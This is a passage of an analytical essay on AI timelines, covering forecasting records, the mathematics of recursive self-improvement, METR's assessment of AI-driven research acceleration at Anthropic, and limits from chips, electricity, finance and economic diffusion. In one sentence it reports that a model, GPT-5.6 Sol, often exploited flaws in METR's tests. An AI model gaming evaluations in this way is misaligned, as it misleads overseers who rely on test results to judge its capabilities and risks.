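Enthusiasts have overestimated public concern more clearly. The forecasters in Epoch AI's analysis expected 2% of Americans to name computers or technology as the country's most important problem by the end of 2025, but only about 0.6% did. An older analysis by Open Philanthropy found a similar pattern in a Metaculus tournament, where forecasters underestimated progress on benchmarks but overestimated growth in computing power and, to a lesser extent, economic indicators. Later forecasts did not overestimate revenue, however.

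Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting world events has also held so far, but only barely. In the second quarter of 2025, professional forecasters on Metaculus easily beat a team of the best AI forecasters, by about 20 points per question. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports a lead of 0.26 points a year later, far too small to distinguish from chance.

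The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* describes a similar result from July 2026 on the institute's own benchmark. Earlier that year, the median superforecaster expected AI to overtake the superforecasters' score on it by 2028, according to Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench*. Good Judgment objects that the questions settled so far favour AI because they are short-range and rich in data. The company employs superforecasters, so it has an interest in the matter, but its objection is reasonable and also applies to human forecasters' records.

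### From benchmarks to society

Nearly every forecast with a known outcome was for less than five years ahead, and most were of a regularly published number. It is unclear whether the people who got these right can also be trusted about 2050. The Forecasting Research Institute tested a version of this question by comparing each participant's accuracy on the 38 questions with their estimates of various catastrophic risks by 2100. The correlations were all close to zero, meaning that accurate forecasters were about as worried as inaccurate ones.

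The 2025 survey supports the same conclusion. People who expected HLMI by 2030 made bolder benchmark forecasts than those who expected it later, but the two groups were about equally accurate. One reason is that people who agree about benchmarks can still disagree about what they mean. Epoch AI gives the example of Eli Lifland and Ege Erdil. Erdil, co-founder of the AI company Mechanize, has argued that human-level AI is decades away because he considers benchmarks a poor measure of how close it is, so fast progress on benchmarks doesn't refute his view.

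The record therefore counts most against forecasters who expected slow social change because they expected slow technical progress. Many of the superforecasters and surveyed researchers probably reasoned this way, and they ought to bring their later dates forward too. The record counts much less against Narayanan and Kapoor, whose forecast depends more on adoption. The record on adoption is short and mixed. Companies are earning far more from AI than almost anyone expected, but its use at work has exceeded forecasts by less than two percentage points.

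The next batch of forecasts from the 2022 tournament can be scored in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom, author of an influential book on superintelligence, will have said by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%. Todd's review and the Olympiad result suggest that both numbers are too low, but governments will have to decide which forecasters to trust before 2030.

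## Whether AI research done by AI will keep speeding up

The forecasts of superintelligence within a few years assume that AI research will keep speeding up once AI does most of it. Most people who expect a slower transition accept that AI already helps, but they think each improvement will be harder to find than the last, so the acceleration will fade unless companies keep adding chips and people.

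Part of the argument is over what "recursive self-improvement" means. Two researchers point out in a July 2026 note published by METR (2026) that some writers use the term for any feedback from better AI to faster research, while others reserve it for runaway growth or for research without people. They prefer to ask whether the acceleration is self-sustaining. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026), which they wrote with seven other economists, defines this as a rate of improvement that rises as the technology gets better, even without added input from outside.

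### The condition for an intelligence explosion

Let S be the quality of AI software, meaning how much work it gets out of a given number of chips, and let I be all the research effort that has gone into it so far. Suppose that quality grows as a power of effort:

S = I^r

The exponent r measures the returns to research. Now suppose that AI does all the research and the number of chips stays the same. Software that is twice as good then provides twice as much AI labour, so effort accumulates in proportion to S:

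dI/dt = kS = kI^r

Starting from I = 1, the solution for any r other than 1 is

I(t) = [1 − (r − 1)kt]^(−1/(r − 1))

If r is greater than 1, the bracket shrinks to zero and I becomes infinite at t = 1/[(r − 1)k]. If r is less than 1, the bracket keeps growing, and software keeps improving but at a falling percentage rate. If r equals 1, growth is exponential.

With r = 0.7, each doubling of software quality takes 2.7 times as much research as the one before. The labour has only doubled, so each doubling takes 35% longer than the last. With r = 1.3, each doubling takes 1.7 times as much research, and twice the labour finishes it in 15% less time. The table assumes that the first doubling takes six months.

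| Returns to research | Length of each doubling, compared with the last | Time for ten doublings (a thousandfold improvement) |
|---|---|---|
| r = 0.7 | 35% longer | About 27 years |
| r = 1 | The same | 5 years |
| r = 1.3 | 15% shorter | About 2 years 8 months |

Economists usually split r into two parts. Twice as many researchers working at once get less than twice as much done, because they duplicate each other's work, and ideas get harder to find as the easy ones run out. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), a paper from the research group Forethought, writes this as

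dS/dt = δ × L^λ × S^(1 − β)

where L is labour, δ a constant, λ is lower the more researchers duplicate each other's work, and β is higher the faster ideas run out. If AI supplies the labour, L grows with S, and growth explodes only if λ is greater than β. The r above is in effect λ/β.

We can't tell from history whether r is above 1. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* cites studies of past software, including one by Forethought's Tom Davidson and a co-author, which found that progress would not have kept speeding up by itself with a fixed number of researchers. But an intelligence explosion depends on AI adding to the number of researchers, which it hardly did in the years those studies cover.

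### Limits set by time and computing power

The formula assumes that every improvement helps with the next one immediately. In practice, a company has to design, train and test a model before the model can help build its successor. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* proves that growth can't reach infinity in finite time unless this delay, the *generation time*, shrinks towards zero quickly enough. In the r = 1.3 example, the sixth doubling would take less than three months. If no company can produce a new generation in under three months, the formula stops applying at about the sixth doubling.

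This is only partly reassuring, because each generation could still bring a bigger gain than the last, and progress would then grow faster than any exponential without becoming infinite. Nobody in the field seems to expect literally infinite progress anyway, so the important question is how far AI gets before some limit stops it.

A shortage of computing power could stop the acceleration much earlier, because researchers need chips to test their ideas. If labour and experiments matter equally, four times as much labour only doubles the pace of research. Effort then accumulates in proportion to the square root of S, and an explosion requires r to exceed 2, so even an r of 1.3 would lead to a slowdown. But more efficient software lets the same chips run more experiments. If the computing power needed for each experiment falls as fast as the supply of labour grows, the threshold returns to 1.

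Labour and experiments may not matter equally, and much depends on how easily one can replace the other, which economists measure by the *elasticity of substitution*. Suppose a company gets a hundred times as much research labour but no more chips for experiments. Under the standard formula, research becomes about 30 times as fast with an elasticity of 2, and ten times as fast with an elasticity of 1. With an elasticity of 0.5, it becomes a little less than twice as fast, and extra labour can never more than double its speed.

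Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate the elasticity from data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. They fitted two versions of the formula and got divergent results. Until there is a better way to measure the elasticity, the evidence doesn't support a confident claim about whether a shortage of chips would prevent an explosion. The July note lists other things that could end an acceleration early, including a shortage of data and AI whose gains are confined to research. It doesn't find the evidence for any of them overwhelming, and concludes that a long and rapid acceleration can't be ruled out.

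### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The most direct evidence that AI is already speeding up AI research comes from one company. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) followed eleven weeks of access to the company, from 12 August to 29 October. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of two and a half full-time people interviewed roughly fifteen employees and studied internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave METR free use of its models.

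METR compared AI progress since October 2025 with progress over the previous nineteen months, using Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score.

| Basis of the estimate | Pace since October 2025, compared with March 2024 to October 2025 |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's models, main analysis | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5–2.8) |
| Other reasonable ways to analyse the data | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
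| Models from all developers included | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgment | About 2 times, with 1.3 or 3 no surprise |

METR offers two explanations for the lower figure with all developers. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would make the later rise look steeper than it was, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' are.

The acceleration is hard to see from outside AI companies. Mowshowitz (2026) accepts in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that released models alone could be read as showing a single jump, with Anthropic's Mythos, and no other change of pace. The scores of unreleased models make that interpretation implausible. METR got those scores from the company's records, and Brinsa (2026) notes in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that METR did not ask to try the models itself.

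Faster progress could also have causes other than AI's help. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures but attributed it to reasoning models, a new way of training and running AI. METR's comparison period already includes the first year of those models, so their arrival can't easily explain a further doubling. METR is also confident that the computing power Anthropic uses for training did not start growing faster. It guesses that AI caused about 80% of the current acceleration, although other causes probably mattered more in late 2025.

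On METR's main estimate, AI accounts for 80% of the extra 0.9, which gives a speed-up of about 1.7 from AI alone. The AI Futures Project used this figure for its latest dates. If the same share applied to the estimate for all developers, AI's contribution would be only about 1.3. According to Mowshowitz, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected 1.15 to 1.3 for this year. The 1.7 is well above that range and the 1.3 is at the top of it, so whether METR's result is surprising depends on which estimate is right.

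Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. Outsiders have to take this finding largely on trust, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks. Anthropic's stated reason was that the information could help other AI developers.

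There are some reasons to be wary of METR's assessment. *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Salvaggio, 2026) describes METR as having close ties to the industry. The assessment came out about two weeks before Anthropic was due to sell shares to the public. METR also disclosed that a member of its team had received a job offer from Anthropic during talks with the company and had declined it. A colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work. On the other hand, METR had kept control of its conclusions and had publicly criticised Anthropic's reasoning before. The public evidence is good enough to show that Anthropic's progress has sped up, but it is much weaker on how much of the speed-up is due to AI.

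Anthropic had been more cautious in its public risk report in August, which described the speed-up from AI as significant but less than twofold. Brinsa reports that Anthropic admitted in the private version that the factor might plausibly exceed 2, and that METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators. Anthropic's safety policy treats a doubling caused by AI as a threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the models of mid-July posed little catastrophic risk, but said they might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

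### From doubled progress to tenfold labour

If AI has doubled the pace of progress, it must have sped up the researchers by far more than twofold. Cotra (2026) calculates how much in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. She now works at METR, but she took no part in the assessment and has not seen the redacted evidence.

She starts from effective compute, the product of training computation and algorithmic efficiency. Training computation is growing no faster than before, so better algorithms must account for the whole acceleration. If algorithms normally supply a share a of progress, and x is how many times faster they now have to improve, then

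(1 − a) + a × x = 2

If algorithms normally supply half of progress, x is 3, and if they supply two thirds, x is 2.5. Cotra gives the same range, 2.5 to 3, but widens it to 2 to 3 because the size of the speed-up and AI's share of it are uncertain.

Cotra next assumes that labour and computing power for experiments matter equally, in which case the pace of algorithmic progress rises with the square root of labour. AI would then have to multiply labour by four to nine to make algorithms improve two to three times as fast. Faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so Anthropic would need more and more labour just to maintain its new pace. Cotra estimates that after several months the necessary multiple would be about ten, with a lot of uncertainty either way.

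Cotra means that it is as if everyone at Anthropic lived through ten days for each day that passed outside. Giving each researcher nine more colleagues would usually achieve less, since ten people rarely get ten times as much done in an hour as one. She doubts that Anthropic could have matched this speedup by hiring any number of people.

The square root is the weakest step. If algorithms have to improve three times as fast, a fivefold increase in labour is enough when labour's exponent is 0.7 instead of 0.5, but an exponent of 0.3 requires an almost fortyfold increase. The starting figure matters just as much. If AI has sped up overall progress only 1.3-fold, the first two steps imply between 2 and 2.6 times the labour. A large estimate of the increase in labour isn't clearly evidence for an explosion, because the more labour it took to double the pace, the less each further increase will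 add.

Cotra notes that her figure is close to the uplift of about 12 that Anthropic's staff informally report. This is weak confirmation. METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic risk report in May and concluded that the company's staff survey provided little evidence, partly because the sample was small and people are bad at judging how much AI helps them.

Kwa (2026), also at METR, started from the amount of code to avoid relying on people's impressions. Anthropic reported that in the second quarter of 2026 each contributor merged eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. Kwa calculated that, under standard economic assumptions, coding agents alone must have more than doubled what a researcher gets done. But the calculation assumes that the code is as good as before and no more long-winded, which is doubtful when an extra thousand lines take almost no effort to write. Others at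 METR disagree with his conclusion.

### Automated research and research taste

Anthropic reports that AI's role in its own work has grown quickly. According to its *When AI builds itself*, staff wrote their own code until 2023, then pasted in short passages from chatbots, and in 2025 began handing whole files to coding agents. By May 2026, Claude was writing 80% of the code the company merged. In a September post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that Claude had led 26% of its AI research and development work in August, under human supervision, compared with less than 1% in February. Anthropic's own models produced the ratings behind this estimate. The share of work at the highest level of automation was still zero.

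These figures measure who does the work, and AI could do much of the routine work without affecting the choice of experiments, which the AI Futures Project considers the next barrier. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) directly tested skill at choosing experiments, using eight open-ended AI research tasks. Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 human experts, at least two for each task. A model designed experiments and interpreted the results, while a fixed coding agent ran them. They compared how much computing power the model and the best human expert needed to reach the same score. By their definition, a researcher who needs half as much has twice the experimental taste.

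Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as the best expert attempt on each task. The leading models' efficiency had doubled every 14 months until December 2025 and every three months since. This matters for the limit set by chips because halving the number of experiments an AI needs has the same benefit as doubling the computing power available for them.

The 95% interval for the doubling time runs from 1.7 to 5 months, so a year at this pace could bring anywhere from a fivefold to a 130-fold gain. TasteVal also doesn't measure the ability to pick interesting problems, which Jaffe and Sherburn count as part of research taste, because they supplied the problems themselves. METR's assessment suggests that a real gap remains, since it found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training without people. Anthropic's researchers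 did describe "signs of life".

### Naam's estimate of the loop

Ramez Naam accepts that AI is helping to improve itself and expects very fast progress by the standards of almost any other technology. But in *Where’s the “intelligence explosion”?*, Naam (2026) estimates that this feedback would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself, let alone run away. He argues that real research is harder than benchmarks suggest, that impressive gains in AI's output bring sharply diminishing returns, and that companies have needed exponentially more resources just to keep up the old pace, so better AI may be necessary to prevent a slowdown.

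He also wrote in September that there was no sign of runaway acceleration. METR's data, published six weeks later, seriously weaken that claim, at least for Anthropic. But they don't refute his estimate of the loop's strength. A self-sustaining acceleration would continue even if computing power stopped growing, and Anthropic's kept growing throughout the year, though no faster than before. A loop well below the threshold could still double the pace for a while if companies kept adding chips.

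Naam's number is also uncertain, because it relies on the model in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, and two of that paper's authors call their figures a very loose first draft. The least certain figure is how much a better model speeds up algorithmic progress, and the strength of the feedback loop depends on it. Naam notes that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI and that he may be doing the same.

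### Whether automated tasks mean faster science

Narayanan's objection would apply even if the returns to research were high. In his September reply to Anthropic's automation figures, he distinguished six things that people tend to conflate: delegating a task, automating it, automating a whole process, faster progress, recursive self-improvement and an intelligence explosion. He cites software companies as a precedent. In many of them, AI now writes nearly all the code, but they release products only moderately faster, and it is unclear whether their users are better off.

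He also describes a "production-progress paradox" in science, in which individual researchers have been producing more while science as a whole has, by most measures, been advancing more slowly. He thinks AI could make this worse, because researchers who all consult similar models will tend to have similar ideas. The damage wouldn't be visible at first, since papers are easy to count but progress becomes clear only in retrospect.

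METR's assessment partly addresses this because it measured how good Anthropic's models became, not how many tasks the company automated or how much code it wrote. On that measure, progress did get faster. But the measure consists of well-specified tasks, which are the easiest to improve on deliberately, and models already score close to the maximum on many of the benchmarks. One year of faster progress is also too short to show whether researchers are running out of different ideas.

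A related doubt is whether AI research has goals clear enough for AI to pursue without people. Cindy Wu objected that the hard part of building AGI is turning vague concepts into measures that an AI can't game. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, Dwarkesh Patel (2026) replies that AI research has many such measures, including how well a model predicts text it has not seen, how quickly it masters an unfamiliar video game, and whether a model trained only on writing from before 1700 could work out general relativity. Progress on one measure also tends to carry over to others. For example, researchers invented the transformer, the design behind today's language models, to translate text, but it turned out to be good at generating images too.

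Wu also accused Patel of avoiding the hard part by assuming that AI will take over producing training data. Patel and a Princeton student, Jerry Han, tested public data sets and model designs from 2019 to 2026 and found that better data explained more of the progress in *pre-training*, the first stage of training, than better designs did. The data improved mainly because of filtering text and generating artificial text. Machine-learning researchers do this work, so AI might take it over.

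This answer is good for pre-training but less convincing for the later stages, where companies try to make models useful at messy work. Patel concedes that GPT-6 can solve a Millennium Prize problem but can't edit his videos. Wu's worry about gaming is also well founded, since GPT-5.6 Sol often exploited flaws in METR's tests. Even an AI with clear goals and plenty of data can face diminishing returns, so Patel's replies don't settle how strong the feedback loop will be.

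### What would decide it

Each doubling of algorithmic efficiency lets a company do more research with the same chips and staff, but the next doubling also takes more research. The loop sustains itself only if the research a company can do grows by a larger factor than the research needed. In the examples above, the research a company can do grows by a factor of 2 with each doubling, while the research needed grows by a factor of 2.7 when r is 0.7 and 1.7 when r is 1.3.

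A company could get the first number from its own research records. It could estimate the second by giving similar teams the same computing budget, some with its newest model and others with a model from six months earlier, and measuring how much each team improves an algorithm. The July note calls for AI companies to publish more such data. Anthropic has at least some of it, since METR saw the company's estimates of algorithmic progress but could not publish them.

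Without such data, outsiders can judge only by the pace of improvement. If Anthropic is still improving its models at about twice the old rate in late 2027, both sides will be able to cite that as support, because Cotra's arithmetic implies that even a constant pace requires ever more help from AI. If the pace has risen to four times the old rate without faster growth in computing power, Naam's estimate will be very hard to defend. A return to the old rate while computing power kept growing as before would count heavily against an explosion.

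## Whether chips, electricity and money will keep growing

So far AI has improved while its supplies of computing power, electricity, data and money have all grown much faster than the world economy. None of them can outgrow the economy indefinitely, and growth in several will probably slow around 2030. This hardly matters to someone who expects superintelligence in 2028, but anyone who predicts a date in the 2030s or later has to account for how the slowdown would affect progress.

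### Training computation and chips

The computation used in the largest training runs has grown about fourfold a year over the last decade, according to *From AGI to ASI* (2026). Together with better algorithms, this raises effective compute about tenfold a year, an estimate the paper describes as conservative. Forecasts based on effective compute project that this growth will continue until something stops it.

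The supply of chips is growing more slowly than that. Epoch AI estimates that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has doubled about every nine months since 2024. That is 2.5-fold growth a year, down from roughly sixfold in 2023, when the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4 set off a rush for Nvidia's new H100 chip. Growth may have slowed further since then, but the apparent slowdown isn't statistically significant and may only reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips.

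Epoch AI estimates that most of the world's AI computing power probably doesn't go to the leading developers, so for a while they can increase their computing power faster than the chip supply grows. But if a company's computing power grows fourfold a year and the world's grows 2.5-fold, the company's share rises 1.6-fold each year. A company that started with a 10% share would need every AI chip in the world within about five years.

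Memory is the most immediate limit on chip production. The International Energy Agency, which advises governments on energy, reports in *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* that high-bandwidth memory, an essential part of AI chips, is scarce and will probably remain so until at least the end of 2027.

### Electricity

Epoch AI finds that the computing power of the largest single AI data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024. Its electrical capacity has doubled only every ten months, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, because newer chips do more work per watt. At that pace, a record of one gigawatt would grow to 64 gigawatts in five years. The United Kingdom needs about 50 gigawatts at its peak. The IEA calculates that fewer than 100 large AI projects now planned would together need roughly as much as the United Kingdom does, according to Eastmoney's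 summary of the IEA report, *国际能源署：数据中心投资激增或使全球电网不堪重负* (2026).

In its *World Energy Outlook* of November 2026, the IEA projects that data centres of all kinds will use about 1,000 terawatt-hours a year by 2030, double today's level (Kitson, *CO₂ emissions from data centres will rise by 70% by 2030*, 2026). The figure comes from a scenario based on governments' stated policies (Euronews, *Data centre energy demand could double by 2030, IEA warns*, 2026). An earlier IEA projection of 950 terawatt-hours was equal to only about 3% of world demand, so the difficulty is delivering a lot of electricity to particular places quickly, not generating enough worldwide.

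Grid connections are slow, so some American data centre developers plan to generate power on site from natural gas. The IEA calculates that a reliable on-site supply takes 30% to 70% more generating capacity than the data centre itself needs. Orders for gas turbines rose 70% in 2025, and manufacturers can't keep up. Only about a fifth of these on-site projects have started clearing land or building.

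The IEA's figures imply a marked slowdown in the growth of computing power. Its earlier report projects that AI-focused data centres will triple their electricity use between 2025 and 2030. The records for single sites suggest that computing power per watt improves about 1.4-fold a year, so three times the electricity would run about 18 times the computing power. Growth of 2.5-fold a year would instead multiply computing power almost 100-fold over the same five years. The comparison is rough, since the most advanced sites aren't typical, but the gap is too wide for both trends to hold.

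The median expert in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* also expected a slowdown, though a later one, predicting that AI's share of American electricity would rise from about 1% to 7% by 2030 and then only to 12% by 2040.

### Data

A common rule of thumb is that training data should grow with the square root of computation, so if computation grows fourfold each year, data should double. The amount of text people write doesn't double each year, but developers can filter text better, generate artificial text, or train AI on tasks with checkable answers, where its own attempts provide new data. Such tasks are scarce outside mathematics and programming.

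*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) gives a hint of what a data shortage does. It compares models of different sizes within two families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. Time horizons rose fairly steadily with training computation but levelled off somewhat among the largest models. One possible reason is that all the Llama models learned from the same text, and correcting for this made the trend straighter. A data shortage would therefore show up in a forecast as a smaller gain from each doubling of computation.

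### Money

Much of the money comes from the *hyperscalers*, the companies that run the largest data centres. Their capital spending rises from $416 billion in 2025 to $777 billion in 2026, according to Vanguard's *Hyperscaler capital expenditures (actual and consensus)*.

Epoch AI used the filings of Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle to compare this spending with the cash their businesses bring in. Spending was growing about 70% a year and operating cash flow about 23%. At those rates, spending would overtake cash flow around the third quarter of 2026. Oracle's spending had already overtaken its cash flow, while Microsoft's wouldn't until 2028 on current trends. All five companies were still profitable, partly because accounting rules spread the cost of a data centre over its working life.

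The squeeze on cash is clearest in Amazon's filings. Its free cash flow, the money left after capital spending, fell from about $26 billion to $1.2 billion in a year, The Next Web (2026) reported in July. The five companies are now borrowing, issuing shares and leasing on a large scale, according to FactSet (2026). The bond investor PIMCO found that hyperscalers' filings list $822 billion of future lease commitments that don't yet appear on their balance sheets, up from $675 billion at the end of February.

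AI developers plan projects that cost far more than they earn. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) nevertheless concludes from Anthropic's expansion that a lack of finance is unlikely to be the first thing to stop growth. Investors have been willing to pay so far, but that will last only as long as they expect a return.

### How many doublings are left

If spending is now X, world output is W, and AI can take at most a share s of it, the number of doublings left is

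n = log₂(s × W / X)

The hyperscalers' $777 billion can serve as X, although it leaves out other investors and includes some spending unrelated to AI. Suppose W is $120 trillion. If spending grows 70% a year, it doubles about every 16 months.

| Ceiling on spending, as a share of world output | Yearly spending at the ceiling | Doublings left | Year reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | $2.4 trillion | 1.6 | 2028 |
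| 5% | $6 trillion | 2.9 | 2030 |
| 10% | $12 trillion | 3.9 | 2031 |

Raising the ceiling on spending from 2% to 10% of world output would let growth continue for only about three more years. Growth in world output would add a few months. For comparison, Epoch AI estimates that computing infrastructure accounted for 1.4% of American GDP in early 2026, twice its earlier share.

Financial analysts expect the slowdown sooner. The consensus forecast in Vanguard's chart levels off at $1.1–1.2 trillion a year from 2027 to 2030. But the consensus for 2026 rose from $485 billion to $730 billion between January and July, so its figures for later years deserve little trust. Bank of America expects total data-centre spending of $2.1 trillion by 2028, according to EconoTimes' *AI Demand Could Lift Data Center Spending to $2.1 Trillion by 2028* (2026).

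Computing power would keep growing after spending levelled off, because chips improve. If spending grows 1.7-fold a year and the computing power sold grows 2.5-fold, each dollar buys roughly 1.5 times as much as the year before. If spending stayed flat, the computing power sold would take almost two years to double instead of nine months.

### Why the yearly probability falls

Whitfill and colleagues worked out what such a slowdown would do to the time horizon. In their model the horizon depends on effective compute, and researchers improve algorithms by running experiments, which also require chips. It follows that

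growth rate of time horizon = c × growth rate of computing power

where c is a constant that they estimated from OpenAI's record between 2018 and 2025. If growth in computing power halves, so does growth in the horizon. Adding human researchers to the model barely changes this, since the horizon's growth still falls by about 45%.

If spending follows OpenAI's projections, in which growth slows from about 2028, the formula implies that AI would complete month-long tasks half the time in 2033 instead of 2029. At 80% reliability, the delay is seven years. Harder milestones are delayed more because more of the progress towards them has to happen after the slowdown begins.

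These dates are already out of date. At the pace METR measured in November, AI would complete month-long tasks in 2027, before the slowdown starts. A strictly proportional rule also can't explain the recent acceleration at Anthropic, where training computation was growing no faster than before. That acceleration probably came from AI's help with research, which Whitfill and colleagues deliberately left out of their formula. The formula is a better guide to what happens if that help turns out to be weak.

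By the same reasoning, the yearly chance of advanced AI in many timelines is high while inputs grow quickly and falls afterwards. Suppose a forecaster thinks AGI needs up to ten more tenfold increases in effective compute, with each equally likely to be the last required. Suppose also that effective compute grows tenfold a year from the start of 2027 to the end of 2030, then only twofold a year, because spending has levelled off and algorithmic progress has slowed in proportion.

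| | No slowdown | Slowdown after 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of AGI by the end of 2030 | 40% | 40% |
| Chance in 2031, if it hasn't arrived | 17% | 5% |
| Date by which the chance reaches 50% | End of 2031 | Spring 2034 |
| Date by which the chance reaches 90% | End of 2035 | 2047 |

The slowdown moves the median by little more than two years but the 90% date by almost twelve. Eli Lifland's forecast of December 2025 had a similar long tail. The drop in 2031 happens because the world would be trying out new levels of effective compute less than a third as fast, not because of any new evidence about AI.

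### What could lift the limits

The table assumes that algorithms improve more slowly as growth in chips slows. Whitfill and colleagues estimate that algorithms have been improving about 3.5-fold a year (95% interval: about 2-fold to 37-fold). If that rate continued after spending levelled off, effective compute would still grow about fivefold a year, and the drop in probability would be much smaller. Whether it could continue depends on how much a shortage of experiments holds back automated research.

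Growing revenue could also raise the limit on AI spending. At 5% of world output, yearly spending would be about 60 times what OpenAI and Anthropic together were earning in July 2026. If their revenue kept growing fourfold a year, the rate the AI Futures Project reported for the leading companies in late 2025, it would reach that level in about three years, sooner than spending would. Revenue can't grow this fast for long unless AI takes over a large part of the world's paid work, so anyone who expects revenue to raise the limit is also forecasting very rapid economic change.

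Robots could in principle build the power stations and chip factories, as they do in *AI 2027*, but the AI directing them would already have to be very advanced. Robotics therefore strengthens forecasts in which AI comes close to that level before 2030, but adds little support to those in which progress stalls earlier. The IEA argues more modestly that present investment in relieving shortages could let electricity demand grow faster after 2030 than it projects.

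### If investment collapses

A ceiling would slow growth in spending, but a loss of confidence could make spending fall even if chips and electricity were available. The IEA notes that data centres now cost too much for companies to pay for out of their own funds, so construction depends on market sentiment. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that some forecasters on the LEAP panel attribute the building boom to a bubble. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* includes an OECD scenario in which AI progress stalls by 2030, with a large drop in investment as one possible cause. In that scenario, AI handles tasks that take people hours but is unreliable and needs a lot of help. AI has already passed that level, at least in software.

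A collapse in spending would delay new data centres and larger training runs most. If spending halved and stayed there, and each dollar still bought 1.5 times as much computing power as the year before, yearly purchases of computing power would return to their old level in just under two years. On the present trend, they would have grown about fivefold by then. Chip makers would probably cut their research in a crash, which would lengthen the delay.

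If AI investment crashed, existing data centres would keep running, and cheap computing power might encourage more firms to use AI. A crash would least affect the forecast of gradual change, because that forecast doesn't depend on better models. It would affect the shortest timelines only if it came soon. A crash in 2029, for example, would be too late to prevent a Superhuman AI Researcher from arriving in 2027.

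Forecasters can account for a collapse in investment by giving it its own probability. For example, if a collapse is 25% likely, and AGI has a 40% chance of arriving by 2030 without one and a 25% chance with one, the overall chance is about 36%. The cause of a collapse matters as well as its size. If investors pulled out because interest rates rose, the delay would be roughly the time it took to make up the lost computing power. If they pulled out because new models had stopped improving, forecasters would have reason to move their dates back much further.

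## How fast AI will spread through the economy and raise output

Investors will keep paying for data centres only if AI adds enough to the economy to repay them, and forecasters disagree widely about how much it will add. AI Frontiers' *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* (2026) collects forecasts that AI will add anywhere from 0.1 to 30 percentage points to annual growth over the next decade. Hardly anyone would notice an increase at the low end of that range, while one at the high end would double output in less than three years.

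Most economists' estimates are near the bottom of this range. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) cites a Penn Wharton projection that AI will make the American economy only 1.5% larger by 2035. It also cites an OECD estimate that AI could add 0.4 to 1.3 points a year to labour productivity growth in the countries most exposed to it.

### Acemoglu's calculation

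The best-known low estimate comes from the MIT economist Daron Acemoglu, in *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024). He estimated AI's effect on *total factor productivity*, which is how much an economy produces from a given amount of labour and capital. His method multiplies three numbers:

productivity gain = share of work AI could affect × share of that work worth automating within ten years × cost saving

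Acemoglu estimated that about 20% of tasks are exposed to AI, and that using it would be profitable for 23% of those within ten years. In experiments, AI had cut labour costs by an average of 27%. Labour makes up a little over half the cost of the tasks concerned, so he put the saving in total cost at about 14.4%. Multiplying 20%, 23% and 14.4% gives a productivity gain of 0.66% over the decade, or about 0.07% a year. His estimates for GDP are somewhat higher, with a midpoint of 1.25% over ten years, according to *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026).

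The table changes the inputs one at a time and then together.

| Assumption | Work affected | Worth automating | Cost saving | Gain in ten years | Extra growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu's figures | 20% | 23% | 14.4% | 0.7% | 0.07 points |
| More work affected | 42% | 23% | 14.4% | 1.4% | 0.14 points |
| More of it worth automating | 20% | 50% | 14.4% | 1.4% | 0.14 points |
| Larger savings | 20% | 23% | 40% | 1.8% | 0.18 points |
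| All three changes | 42% | 50% | 40% | 8.4% | 0.8 points |
| Extreme values | 80% | 80% | 60% | 38% | 3.3 points |

The 42% comes from Penn Wharton Budget Model's *The Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth* (2025), which uses Acemoglu's framework. It is the share of jobs in which AI could automate at least half the activities, so it isn't strictly comparable with Acemoglu's 20%. None of the three changes alone makes AI's effect large, but together they raise it more than twelvefold. The economists Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel questioned some of Acemoglu's inputs and arrived at about 0.7 percentage points a year, ten times his figure.

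Acemoglu's inputs are also out of date. His estimate of the cost savings comes from experiments with early assistants that helped people write documents or answer customers' questions, and the 23% comes from a study of computer vision. AI agents can now finish some software tasks that take a person a week, so the savings and the share of work worth automating should both be higher.

Even the extreme values don't produce explosive growth, because the formula treats AI as a one-off cut in the cost of existing work. It leaves out inventions AI might make and the possibility of using the extra output to build more AI.

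### When output can buy more workers

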